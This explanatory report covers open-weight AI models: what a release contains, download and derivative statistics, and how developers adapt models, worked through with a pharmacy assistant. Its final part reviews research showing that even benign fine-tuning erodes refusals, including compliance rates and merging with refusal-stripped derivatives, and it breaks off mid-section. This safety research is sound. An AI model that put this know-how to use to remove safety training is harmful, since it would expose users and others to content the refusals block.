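# Open-weight AI models and safety tools that developers can customise

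## What is published with an open-weight model, and who builds on it

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run on their own machines and change. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI have all published such models, most of which generate text and computer code. Other leading models, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay on servers run by the company or its partners, and customers send requests to those servers. Once somebody has downloaded a model's weights, the organisation that trained it can no longer monitor that copy or take it back. Several of these organisations also publish safety tools, chiefly separate models that check requests and answers. Product developers decide whether to run these tools and, with some of the newer ones, which rules the tools apply.

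The organisation that trains a model and publishes its weights is the original developer. Anyone who adapts the model or builds a product on it is a downstream developer, and an adapted model is a derivative.

### Weights and the training that sets them

A language model is a large mathematical function. It takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The weights, or parameters, are the adjustable numbers in that function. Small models have a few hundred million weights, and the largest open ones have more than two trillion. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes. Muse Spark Open, a model for coding and multi-step tasks, has 816 billion weights but uses only 42 billion to compute any one token, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight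 Model to Date* (2026). At two bytes per weight, it takes up about 1.6 terabytes. Users often shrink such files by quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. At four bits per weight, Muse Spark Open takes up about 400 gigabytes.

Training sets the numbers in stages. In pretraining, the original developer runs a huge body of text through the model and adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

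L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where x_t is the token that actually came next and p_θ is the probability the model gave it. The loss falls as the model predicts better. The product is a base model, which continues text and does little else: after a question it may produce an answer, or five more questions, and it will usually continue a dangerous request as readily as a harmless one.

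Instruction training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it further on examples of requests with good answers, then usually scores the model's own answers and adjusts the weights to favour those that score well. Safety training uses the same methods to teach the model to refuse harmful or delicate requests or answer them carefully. It changes the same weights that store the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so the download has no separate file containing the refusals, and anyone who can train the model further can change them.

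### Open weights and open source

An open-source model is published with much more than an open-weight one, though people often use the terms as synonyms. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, reserves "open source" for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights, so that others can replicate and study them. Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM meet this definition. Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, the families most people mean by "open models", are open-weight. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall somewhere between, since the company publishes much but not all of the data.

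Few prominent models meet the stricter standard. An analysis in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe asked for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* also cautions that putting a model on a public platform does not necessarily make it meaningfully open.

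The weights are enough to run a model or fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples), so the missing training data hardly matters for those uses. The data matters more to someone who wants to find out what it included about pathogens, for example, or to repeat the pretraining without that material.

### What a release contains

A release is a folder of files with a web page in front of it. The contents vary, but a full one holds most of the following:

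- The weights, often in two versions. Downstream developers who want to shape the model's behaviour themselves start from the base model; most product builders take the instruction-trained version, which includes whatever safety training the original developer did.
- The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and the prompt format, a fixed layout of markers that separates the builder's standing instructions, the user's message and the model's answer. A builder who gets the layout wrong feeds the model text unlike what it saw in instruction and safety training, and its answers become less dependable, refusals included.
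- A licence, which may be a standard permissive one or the company's own, and sometimes an acceptable use policy, the original developer's list of forbidden uses.
- A model card, the document that describes the model's training, abilities, limits and tests.
- Software for running the model and training it further.
- In some cases a companion safety model, usually as a separate download.

Software can be a large part of an open-weight release. Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. The same day, PyTorch announced fast low-level code for running the model and support for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the scoring method described above (*Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). Downstream developers could therefore start retraining the model that day.

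### What stays on the provider's servers

On a hosted service, the model is one part of a longer process. The provider knows which account sent a request and can limit or close that account. A filter may screen the request before it reaches the model. The provider also adds its own instructions, known as a system prompt, before the model answers. A second filter may screen the answer, and monitoring software may look for patterns across many conversations that are not visible in any single message. When someone gets around these checks, the provider can change any of them for every user at once.

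People who download a model's weights get its safety training but not these service-side safeguards. They can also do things that a hosted service may forbid, such as writing any system prompt, forcing the first words of the answer, trying a thousand variants of a request without anyone logging them, or training the model not to refuse. The original developer can publish a corrected version, but the old copies still work.

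Much of the use of open-weight models is through companies that host them on their own servers. Many original developers sell access to their models, and independent companies compete with them by hosting the same weights. Each host chooses its own filters and account rules, so two services running the same model may differ greatly in how well they protect users and other people.

Companion safety models give downstream developers a replacement for filters, one of the safeguards that aren't released with the weights. Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023, five months after Llama 2, the model family it accompanied. Llama Guard is a safety classifier, a separate model that labels a request or an answer as safe or unsafe, and builders could run it on their own machines. Google followed with ShieldGemma in 2024 and Alibaba with Qwen3Guard in 2025. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard,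 which takes the builder's own written rules as part of its input. These classifiers are all separate downloads, and several came out months after the models they accompany. A builder has to download the classifier, run it, pay for the extra computing and decide what happens when it flags something. Downloads offer no equivalent to account checks, monitoring across conversations or the ability to fix every copy at once.

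### The chain from developer to user

Between the original developer and the person who types a request there may be several others, each with a different set of controls.

| Actor | What they control | What lies outside their control |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Training data, safety training, licence, which versions and safety tools to publish | Copies after download |
| Hosting platform, such as Hugging Face or ModelScope | Which files stay available and on what conditions people may fetch them | Copies on private machines |
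| Modifier | Further training, merging and compression; the derivative's name and model card | The original pretraining; what later builders do |
| Product builder | System prompt, filters, safety rules, accounts and logs | What the model learned earlier, unless the builder also retrains it |
| End user | The requests | The builder's safeguards |

One person can fill several of these roles. Someone who runs a model on a laptop is the modifier, builder and user at once, and controls everything in the bottom three rows.

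Developers who modify existing models have become much more important. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main platform for sharing models, reported in its spring survey that independent developers accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022, while industry's share fell from around 70% to 37%. These figures come from *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study by Longpre and colleagues of 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Many independent developers compress, adapt and redistribute other people's models, so users often receive a model from someone other than the organisation that trained it. Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-tune builds, is the third-largest source of derivatives after Alibaba's Qwen and Google, according to Hugging Face's summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research.

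Large companies also modify open-weight models. In the first seven months of 2026, most American open models above 100 billion parameters were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese ones, the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) reported from the same summer survey in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. The chipmakers AMD and Nvidia each published more than 200 new model repositories in that period.

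In September 2026, programs that identified themselves as AI agents created about one in seven of the new repositories on Hugging Face. This figure comes from the autumn edition of Reynolds's survey, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), as reported by the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) in *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). Researchers are another large group of users. At the latest editions of three leading machine-learning conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed models by three to one.

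### How many models, and which ones people use

Hugging Face held more than 3 million public models at the end of November 2026, 凤凰网 reported, up from 2.43 million in January. Most get very few downloads. In the spring survey, the 200 most popular models, about 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. In the summer count, 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads.

The surveys agree less well on rarely downloaded models. In spring Hugging Face put the share of models with fewer than 200 downloads at about half, and in summer at 85.6%. New uploads cannot explain the jump, because the share would have risen only to about 59% even if none of the roughly 530,000 models added between January and July had reached 200 downloads. The two editions must have counted differently. Either way, a safeguard that reached the most downloaded 1.5% of repositories, roughly 44,000,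 would cover nearly all downloads from the platform, but it would miss a rarely downloaded derivative built for harm.

Most downloads are of small models. The median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million parameters, though a minority of very large ones raised the mean to 20.8 billion. These figures include many models that do not converse. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* reports about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months for one of them, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a years-old model that turns sentences into lists of numbers for search engines. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) excludes such models and tracks about 1,500 that generate text. Among those, models of 7 to 9 billion parameters took 33.8% of downloads, and all models below 10 billion took about three quarters. The typical open model that answers questions or writes code is therefore small enough to run on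 one good graphics card, so its user does not need a hosting company, which might add safeguards.

Qwen is the most common base for new derivatives. Lambert and Brand found that its share of these rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while the share of Meta's Llama fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. The 69% is for a single month, but Qwen's share stayed at 40% or more from May 2025 onwards. Counts of Qwen derivatives vary by source. Hugging Face recorded 151,448 in summer, against 82,506 for Google's models, and more than 170,000 in autumn. Alibaba put the number above 300,000 in a statement to Fortune (2026). Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since Hugging Face's spring total rose from 113,000 to over 200,000 when it included every model tagged Qwen.

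Qwen's rise accounts for most of a wider shift from American to Chinese models. By Lambert and Brand's count, Chinese models passed American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. A download here means any request for a model's files, so automated tests that repeatedly fetch the same small model inflate the total, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of people adds only one. Lambert and Brand therefore checked the trend against OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosted models, where the Chinese share of open-model text rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months.

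American and European developers, including Thinking Machines, Mistral, Meta, Nvidia and Reflection, released several prominent models in autumn 2026. Inkling-2-Mini, from Thinking Machines, collected 6,921 likes on Hugging Face in 13 days, a record for a Western model. But likes are a poor guide to what people will build on. theCUBE Research compared the 25 most-liked repositories of 2026 with the 25 most-downloaded and found only one on both lists. No model published that year had reached the top 25 by downloads.

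## How developers adapt an open-weight model

Suppose a small company wants to offer local pharmacies an assistant that answers customers' questions about their medicines. It downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion weights and runs it on a graphics card in its own office, so what customers write about their health never reaches another firm. The assistant's answers need to match the current patient leaflets, use plain language and refer people to a pharmacist when necessary. The assistant also needs to handle questions whose answers can help one person and harm another. For example, a worried parent and someone thinking of suicide may both ask how much paracetamol is dangerous.

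The downloaded model does none of this reliably. The company can change the model's behaviour by writing a page of instructions, by retraining all 8 billion weights, or by several methods in between. Most products combine more than one method.

### Choosing the version to start from

The company first chooses between the base model and the instruction-trained version. Isambard's *LLM Fine-tuning*, a tutorial for users of the British supercomputer Isambard-AI, compares the two kinds of behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked for three tips for staying healthy, the base model gave three tips, then repeated the request and answered it again several times. After about 15 minutes of training on 3,200 example instructions with answers, the model gave three tips and stopped.

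A base model has had no safety training, so a company that turns one into a public assistant has to do all of that work itself, as well as teach the model to answer questions. The company must decide which questions the assistant should refuse, which it should answer with a warning and how it should respond to someone who mentions an overdose. Then it has to write examples of each and test the result.

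An instruction-trained model comes with its original developer's decisions about what to refuse and how to answer. It already declines many dangerous requests, which saves the company much work, but the developer made those decisions for a general chatbot. The model may refuse to tell a carer the maximum daily dose of a drug, or may tell every customer to see a doctor. Original developers rarely publish the training examples that produce such behaviour, so the company has to find it by testing. The Open Source Initiative warns that when developers withhold data and code, their decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model. Further training by the company can also weaken the model's refusals.

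Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists the same training price, $1.463 per million tokens, for the base and instruction-trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B, so price is no reason to prefer either. The pharmacy company chooses the instruction-trained version because it has one engineer and no safety team.

### System prompts and retrieval

In its system prompt, the pharmacy might tell the model to answer only questions about medicines, never to suggest changing a prescribed dose, and to give an emergency number if someone has taken too much. The prompt doesn't change the weights. Writing it takes an afternoon, and the company then pays only for the computing needed to process it with each request. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. About half of the systems in use had prompts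 under 500 tokens. A few had more than 10,000, typically products for outside customers that needed many rules.

Models sometimes ignore an instruction in the prompt, especially in a long conversation or when a user argues against it. A prompt also can't teach a model the contents of a large collection of documents, though it can improve how the model uses what it knows. In *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026), prompting a medical version of Llama to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 55.5% to 59.7% on 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The run took over 30 times as long, which would matter if a user were waiting for an answer.

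Retrieval supplies the model with relevant passages from the leaflets along with each question. The company cuts the leaflets into short passages, and a small embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers. Passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When a customer asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the closest lists and adds them to the prompt. If a manufacturer adds a warning to a leaflet, the company replaces the file and the next answer can use the new text.

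The search needs little extra hardware. In the medical system that *Towards Omni-RAG* (2025) describes, it ran without a graphics card, and a second step that re-sorted the results needed one with only 2 gigabytes of memory. A bigger problem is that the search might return the wrong passage, such as the adult dose for a question about a child, or the leaflet for a drug with a similar name. The model would then give a wrong answer and cite a real source for it. The model may also ignore the retrieved passage and answer from what it learned in training.

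Retrieval usually raises scores on medical tests, by amounts that vary with the questions. *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that retrieval raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score across four question sets from 72.8% to 78.6%. In *Optimizing Medical Question-Answering Systems* (2025), a fine-tuned Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters went from 55.4% to 71.8% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from research abstracts that a search can find. Pharmacy customers misspell drug names and leave out their other medicines, so exam results give little indication of how often the search would find the right leaflet for them.

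### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the builder trains the model on prompts with good answers. The loss is the one from pretraining, except that it usually counts only the tokens of the answer:

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}),

where x is the prompt and y_t is the next token of the good answer. For the pharmacy, a prompt would contain a customer's question and the leaflet passages that the search returned, and the answer would be one that a pharmacist had approved.

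The computing is cheap. If the company has 5,000 examples of about 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, it trains on 15 million tokens. This costs $6.60 at Thinking Machines' price for Qwen3-8B of $0.44 per million tokens. Preparing the examples costs more, because a pharmacist who spent ten minutes on each would need more than 800 hours.

The number of examples a developer needs depends on the task. Isambard's tutorial gives the usual range as hundreds to low millions. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts models, fine-tuned models to write up clinical notes and found that each doubling of the training set, up to 30,000 examples, brought roughly the same improvement.

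Fine-tuning is better at teaching a model how to answer than at teaching it new facts. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to using language models in research on words, describes its capacity to add knowledge as limited. In *Exploring different approaches to customize language models for domain-specific text-to-code generation* (2026), fine-tuning improved small models more than prompt changes did at writing specialised code, a task with strong patterns. Medical tuning doesn't guarantee better medical answers. In the study of retrieval pipelines, the medical Llama scored 55.5% without step-by-step reasoning, and Google's general-purpose Gemma 3 scored 55.9%. Those models differ in more than their medical training, a common problem with such comparisons. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*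 (2026) notes that researchers usually measure fine-tuning and retrieval in separate studies, with different models and tests, so a small developer seldom learns which would improve accuracy more.

The pharmacy company is therefore better off keeping doses and warnings in the leaflets, because a fact learned in training stays in the weights after the leaflet changes. It can use fine-tuning for tone, length and deciding when to call in a pharmacist. The model also learns to repeat mistakes in the training examples, and a model tuned for a narrow task loses some flexibility, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cautions.

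### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning changes every weight and needs a lot of memory. For each weight, the software stores a working copy, a more precise copy, a gradient (how the loss changes with that weight) and two running averages that steady the adjustments. Together these take about 16 bytes per weight, or 128 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the original weights fixed and training a small correction to them. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, and low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, replaces each matrix W that the builder chooses to adapt with

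W' = W + BA.

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is small, often between 8 and 64. The software also multiplies BA by a constant.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, B and A have 4096 × 16 = 65,536 entries each, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the original count. Each row of A detects one pattern in the layer's input, and the matching column of B sets how the output shifts when that pattern appears, so the correction can shift the output in only 16 independent directions. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as downloaded until training begins.

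In Isambard's run, which used rank 16 throughout, LoRA trained 41.9 million numbers, or 0.52% of the total. The share is below 0.8% mainly because the largest matrices within each layer of Llama 3.1 8B measure 4096 by 14,336, and a rank-16 correction to one of those has only 0.5% as many entries. A variant called QLoRA saves more memory by storing the fixed weights at four bits each. The tutorial's estimates for the 8-billion-parameter model, converted to gigabytes, are:

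| Method | What training changes | Memory for weights and training state |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All 8 billion weights | About 128 GB |
| LoRA | The small matrices A and B | About 17 GB |
| QLoRA | The small matrices A and B, with W stored at four bits | About 5 GB |

Actual training runs need more memory, because these figures leave out the intermediate results of each calculation. FinLoRA's *Resource Usage and Cost Analysis* lists about 31 gigabytes for LoRA on the same model at 16 bits and a little over 8 gigabytes at 4 bits. A good consumer graphics card can handle the 4-bit version. Spheron's *GPU VRAM Requirements to Fine-Tune LLMs in 2026* advertised a suitable card for rent at $0.78 an hour in November 2026.

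The result is an adapter, a file of a few hundred megabytes at most that works only with the model it came from. The builder can add BA to W permanently, so the finished model runs as fast as the original, or keep the adapter separate and swap it for another. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, would take up about 354 gigabytes as one model with 100 adapters, compared with 35 terabytes as 100 full copies. The pharmacy company could run one model and keep an adapter for each chain of pharmacies it serves.

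LoRA often performs nearly as well as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compared the two on Llama and Qwen models and found equal results on small and medium-sized datasets, with LoRA using about two thirds of the computation per pass. Matching full fine-tuning required adapting all the layers, whereas Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. LoRA fell behind when the dataset held more information than the adapter could store. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures, even when the models score equally. The results of safety tests on a fully fine-tuned model may therefore not hold for a LoRA version trained on the same examples.

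### Preference training

Some qualities are easier to recognise than to write down. In preference training, the company has the model produce two answers to each question, and a pharmacist marks the better one. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to predict those judgments and then adjusts the assistant to score well with it. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model, as *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) explains, and trains on the pairs themselves. Its loss for one pair is

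L = −log σ(β[log(p_θ(y⁺|x) / p_0(y⁺|x)) − log(p_θ(y⁻|x) / p_0(y⁻|x))]),

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, p_0 the model before this training, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred answer more strongly than it did at the start. The constant β controls how far it can drift from p_0.

The pharmacist's time is again the main expense, though comparing answers is faster than writing them. Training needs probabilities from the earlier model as well as the current one, and adapters keep the computing requirements manageable. The model learns whatever the judges reward, including things they didn't intend. If pharmacists always prefer the more cautious answer, the assistant may learn to tell everyone to ask a pharmacist, and customers will stop using it.

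### Continued pretraining

A developer who wants the model to learn a whole field, or a language it handles badly, can resume pretraining on plain text such as drug monographs, journals, or millions of pages of Welsh. The developer uses the original pretraining loss, computed over every token, and normally lets all the weights change. Google made its medical model MedGemma by further training an existing model on medical data.

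Training on a billion tokens would cost $440 at Thinking Machines' price for Qwen3-8B. But that service trains LoRA adapters, which tend to perform worse than full training on this much text. Full training needs several large graphics cards, and the company must find the text and obtain the right to use it. The model can also lose earlier skills, including its training as an assistant, because plain text rarely looks like a helpful conversation. Many builders therefore continue pretraining from a base model and do the instruction training afterwards, which makes them responsible for all the safety training. A company whose leaflets fit in a search index has little reason to continue pretraining.

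### Merging, distillation and quantization

Merging combines derivatives of the same starting model by arithmetic on their weights. If W_0 is a matrix in the starting model and W_1 and W_2 are the matching ones in two derivatives, a simple merge is

W = W_0 + λ_1(W_1 − W_0) + λ_2(W_2 − W_0),

where the λs set how much of each change to keep. The pharmacy company might merge its own version with one that somebody else had tuned for Polish. Merging needs no training data and takes minutes on an ordinary computer. But the two sets of changes can interfere with each other, and if the Polish version's maker removed its refusals, the merged model may lose them too. Neither maker's tests cover the combination.

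Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. Often this is just supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. An OpenAI model generated the 52,000 examples in Alpaca, the dataset in Isambard's tutorial. If the pharmacy had a teacher write its 5,000 answers, at about 300 tokens each, it would pay less than $60, prompts included, even with the most expensive model on Thinking Machines' list. The smaller model picks up the teacher's errors and refusal habits, and some providers forbid training other models on their models' answers in this way. A pharmacist still has to check the answers, or at least a good sample of them.

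Quantization usually comes last and involves little or no training. Rounding the weights to four bits shrinks the pharmacy's model from 16 gigabytes to about 4, small enough for a laptop in the shop. Developers often quantize a model because their hardware can't hold the full version. In *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of discussions on Hugging Face, people with this problem mainly discussed eight-bit and four-bit versions. Rounding introduces small errors in every layer, and accuracy may drop more on rare drug names or on refusals than it does on average. The company should repeat its tests on the compressed model because that is the version customers will use.

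### What builders choose, and why

Surveys suggest that most developers rely on the lighter methods. *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), from the venture capital firm Amplify Partners, covers more than 1,000 engineers who work with AI. Most adapted a model's behaviour by rewriting prompts, and almost half used retrieval. About 45% used open-weight models, with or without fine-tuning, and over 90% of those engineers also used closed models.

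In 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in use or on trial. Fourteen used models without further training, five used supervised fine-tuning at least some of the time, and one used a model trained by reinforcement learning. Teams said they avoided training mainly because of the work involved and the need to repeat it whenever they moved to a newer model. Only three of the 20 used open models, so the findings describe agent developers in general better than those who download weights. Developers who download weights can also postpone retraining, because no provider can withdraw their copy of the old model.

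Cost and privacy are the most commonly cited reasons for choosing a model. They ranked first in Mozilla's 2026 survey, in which 31% of buyers also prioritised licensing terms and 26% ownership. Among the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, the three that used open models did so either because they handled so many requests that a closed model would have cost too much or because regulations kept them from sharing sensitive data. McKinsey's *Open source in the age of AI* (2025) reports that 60% of the decision makers surveyed saw lower implementation costs with open-source AI than with comparable proprietary tools. For many of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, however, the fees for a closed model were negligible compared with the salaries of the doctors or engineers whose time it saved.

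Developers also commonly adapt models for particular languages and specialist work. The Hugging Face discussions included requests for help with Korean and with reading handwriting, and many people found fine-tuning technically difficult even on small models. Control is another motive. According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the company has closed its fine-tuning service to new users, so a newcomer who wants to change a model's weights has to look elsewhere.

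Many projects with open models never reach customers. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports on 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications in May 2026. Of those who used open models, 51% had them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. Few blamed model quality. They had more trouble with deployment, scaling, maintenance and infrastructure costs, which a hosted service would have handled for them.

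Some adapted models are in regular use. One team interviewed by Pan and colleagues fine-tuned an open model for infrastructure maintenance and ran it on graphics cards the company already owned. Fierce Network's *How should enterprises and telcos think about open weight AI?* reports that AT&T has launched OTel 2.0, a line of open models for telecoms companies. In *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes* (2026), researchers fine-tuned IBM's Granite-8B on a company's own code and gave it to developers for their everyday work. The developers generally preferred its code completions to the original model's, finding them shorter and better, and one found that it also did well on code outside the project it was trained on.

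## How well built-in safety survives further training

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training examples contain nothing harmful. The pharmacy company could train on 5,000 pharmacist-approved answers and end up with an assistant that explains antihistamines better but also helps with requests the downloaded model would have refused. The training software does not flag this, because the loss measures only how well the model predicts the approved answers.

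### The first demonstration

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) were the first to demonstrate the problem clearly, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They tested the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune on OpenAI's servers. They trained both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular sets of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They also trained Llama 2 on LLaVA-Instruct, which deals with images. Each run went through the data once, and the Llama runs used the officially recommended settings.

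To measure safety, the researchers wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that scored 5.

| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
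| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

The starting rates differ slightly because each dataset came with its own system prompt. After training, most answers still fell short of the top harm score, but the share that reached it rose in every case. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally increased that share further. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker categories, so a builder who looks only at the average could miss a serious gap.

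### How general the problem is

Later studies found the same effect in newer models and showed that it depends heavily on the training data. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Most were trained with LoRA on 1,600 examples. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

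Training on datasets of general instructions weakened refusals the most. Among the seven models of conventional design, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs, Dolly in 18 of 21 and a set of coding instructions in 15 of 21. School mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly changed refusal rates by no more than a few points. For example, Llama 3.1 8B gave a numbered plan when asked how to rob a bank after training on Alpaca, but still refused after the same amount of training on mathematics problems. The one exception was OLMo 2 13B, in which the mathematics problems raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points.

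The medical result is only mildly reassuring for the pharmacy company, because the company's training examples are customers' questions with helpful written answers. These resemble the Alpaca dataset more than they resemble exam questions.

How much safety survives also depends on the original model. Ministral 8B complied with 24.3% of the harmful requests before any further training, and with 91.7% in its worst fine-tuned version. Qwen3 32B never went above 21.9%, while Qwen3 8B reached 33.7% with the same method. These figures count all answers that comply, including those that would not have helped a criminal. A small model's plan for a bank robbery may be useless, so the rates are a better measure of how much refusal behaviour remains than of how much danger a model adds.

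Guo, Chen and colleagues found a much faster collapse in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026). They used Qi and colleagues' benchmark and trained Llama 3.1 8B on as few as 100 Alpaca examples, five times over. The last column below gives the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing would earn about 25%.

| Training | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | MMLU score |
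|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

The fully fine-tuned Llama model scored 14 points lower on general ability after training on 100 examples and was close to guessing after 5,000, though Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild compared with the loss of safety. Their training steps were two and a half times as large as those in Qi and colleagues' main Llama runs, which probably explains part of the damage. A competent builder would notice that such a model was broken and discard it. The model in the last row is more worrying because it keeps nearly all its general knowledge and would pass an ordinary quality check, yet it gives unsafe answers to almost half of the harmful requests.

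### Why refusals weaken

The fine-tuning loss does not reward the model for continuing to refuse, so training will adjust the weights to make helpful answers more likely, even if the same adjustment makes refusals less likely. When the fine-tuning data consists of general instructions, every example also teaches the model to start helping straight away, whatever the request.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists the main specific explanations researchers have proposed for why further training weakens safety: safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, safety depends on a small share of the weights, and the far larger body of pretraining data pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour. The similarity between the new examples and the original safety data may also matter. *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025) proposes that the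 changes that make a model more useful overlap with those that make it less safe.

Another theory is that further training weakens safety because a minority of the examples happen to conflict with the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by using two measures of conflict to pick the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. Models trained on these examples still gave unsafe answers to between 53% and 71% of harmful requests, compared with 63% to 83% for models trained on random examples. Careful selection can therefore reduce the damage, but not nearly enough to be relied on.

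Qi and colleagues had suggested that the model might forget its safety training. Cao and colleagues looked for signs of this inside the models. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, to produce each token. The researchers trained a simple classifier, known as a linear probe, to separate harmful from harmless requests using the original model's activations. They then applied the same probe to the fine-tuned versions without retraining it.

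At the end of the user's request, the probe still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 models, including those that complied with most harmful requests. A few tokens later, just before the answer begins, it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models with weakened refusals. The more a model's compliance had risen, the less clearly the probe separated the two kinds at this point. The information that a request is harmful is therefore still present, but it no longer reliably leads to a refusal. Because a probe can't show whether a model uses the information it detects, these results are strong evidence that the models haven't forgotten which requests are harmful, but weaker evidence for any particular mechanism.

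Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by another method. They copied the last layer's activations from a safe model into its fine-tuned version, which restored 96.9% of the lead that refusal words had held over compliant ones. But the last layer's output almost entirely determines the next token, so copying it would restore the refusal no matter where in the model the change had begun. Their better evidence is that refusals are easy to restore. Starting the answer with a fixed phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in one fine-tuned model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another, without any training.

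### What an honest builder can do

System prompts and retrieval are the safest choice because they leave the safety training unchanged. A developer who needs fine-tuning can limit how much of the model changes, add safety examples to the training data and test the result.

LoRA limits the change, and with 100 examples it prevented the collapse in both models that Guo and colleagues tested. With 5,000 examples, the number the pharmacy company has, unsafe answers reached 44.8% in Llama 3.1 8B but only 9.1% in Qwen2.5 7B. LoRA therefore delays the loss of refusals but doesn't prevent it. Cao and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning did more harm than LoRA, with compliance of 41% to 84%. LoRA did less damage to general knowledge here, so a builder with a modest dataset loses little by choosing it. Guo and colleagues also tried a training method that favours weights whose behaviour changes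 little under small adjustments. It helped less than LoRA, leaving 63.3% of Llama's answers unsafe after 100 examples.

Safety examples pair a harmful request with a refusal. Qi and colleagues mixed them into the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo:

- With no safety examples, the harmfulness rate was 31.8%.
- With 250 it was 21.8%, with 500 it was 19.7%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%.

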